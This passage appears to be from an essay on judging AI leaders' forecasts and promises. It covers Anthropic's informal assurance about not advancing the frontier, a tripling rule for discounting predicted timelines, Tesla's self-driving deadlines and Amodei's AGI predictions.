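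Other critics have compared what companies promised with what they did. The campaign group ControlAI's collection *Artificial Guarantees* mostly concerns lobbying, but one entry contrasts a statement that Anthropic would not advance the state of the art with its launch of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it advertised as outperforming competitors. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives a more careful account of the same episode. Amodei had given Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, the impression that Anthropic was committed to not meaningfully advancing the frontier with a launch, but the company had made no firm public promise. It is hard to judge whether a company has kept a private, unwritten assurance, and perhaps the safest rule for outsiders is to give such assurances no weight.

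Todd's rule, which at most triples the time a leader predicts, would not have corrected the self-driving forecasts. In January 2021 Musk gave Tesla about 11 months to make its cars drive more reliably than people, and tripling that would have moved the deadline only to late 2023. Tesla was forecasting performance on public roads, where rare failures kill people. Todd's clearest successes are in mathematics and programming, where a model can fail repeatedly and still succeed. Claims about AI that has to work every time probably deserve a larger discount.

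The boldest forecasts are still unresolved. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Amodei predicted at Davos in January 2025 that systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examined a similar forecast by the company and found it unclear how likely Anthropic thought it was. It predicted that the forecast would prove clearly wrong by mid-2027.

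Todd's rule would put Amodei's prediction between the end of 2027 and late 2033. That range is too wide to help an investor price a share or a legislator choose a deadline, so the rule is probably useful only for promises about the next year or so.
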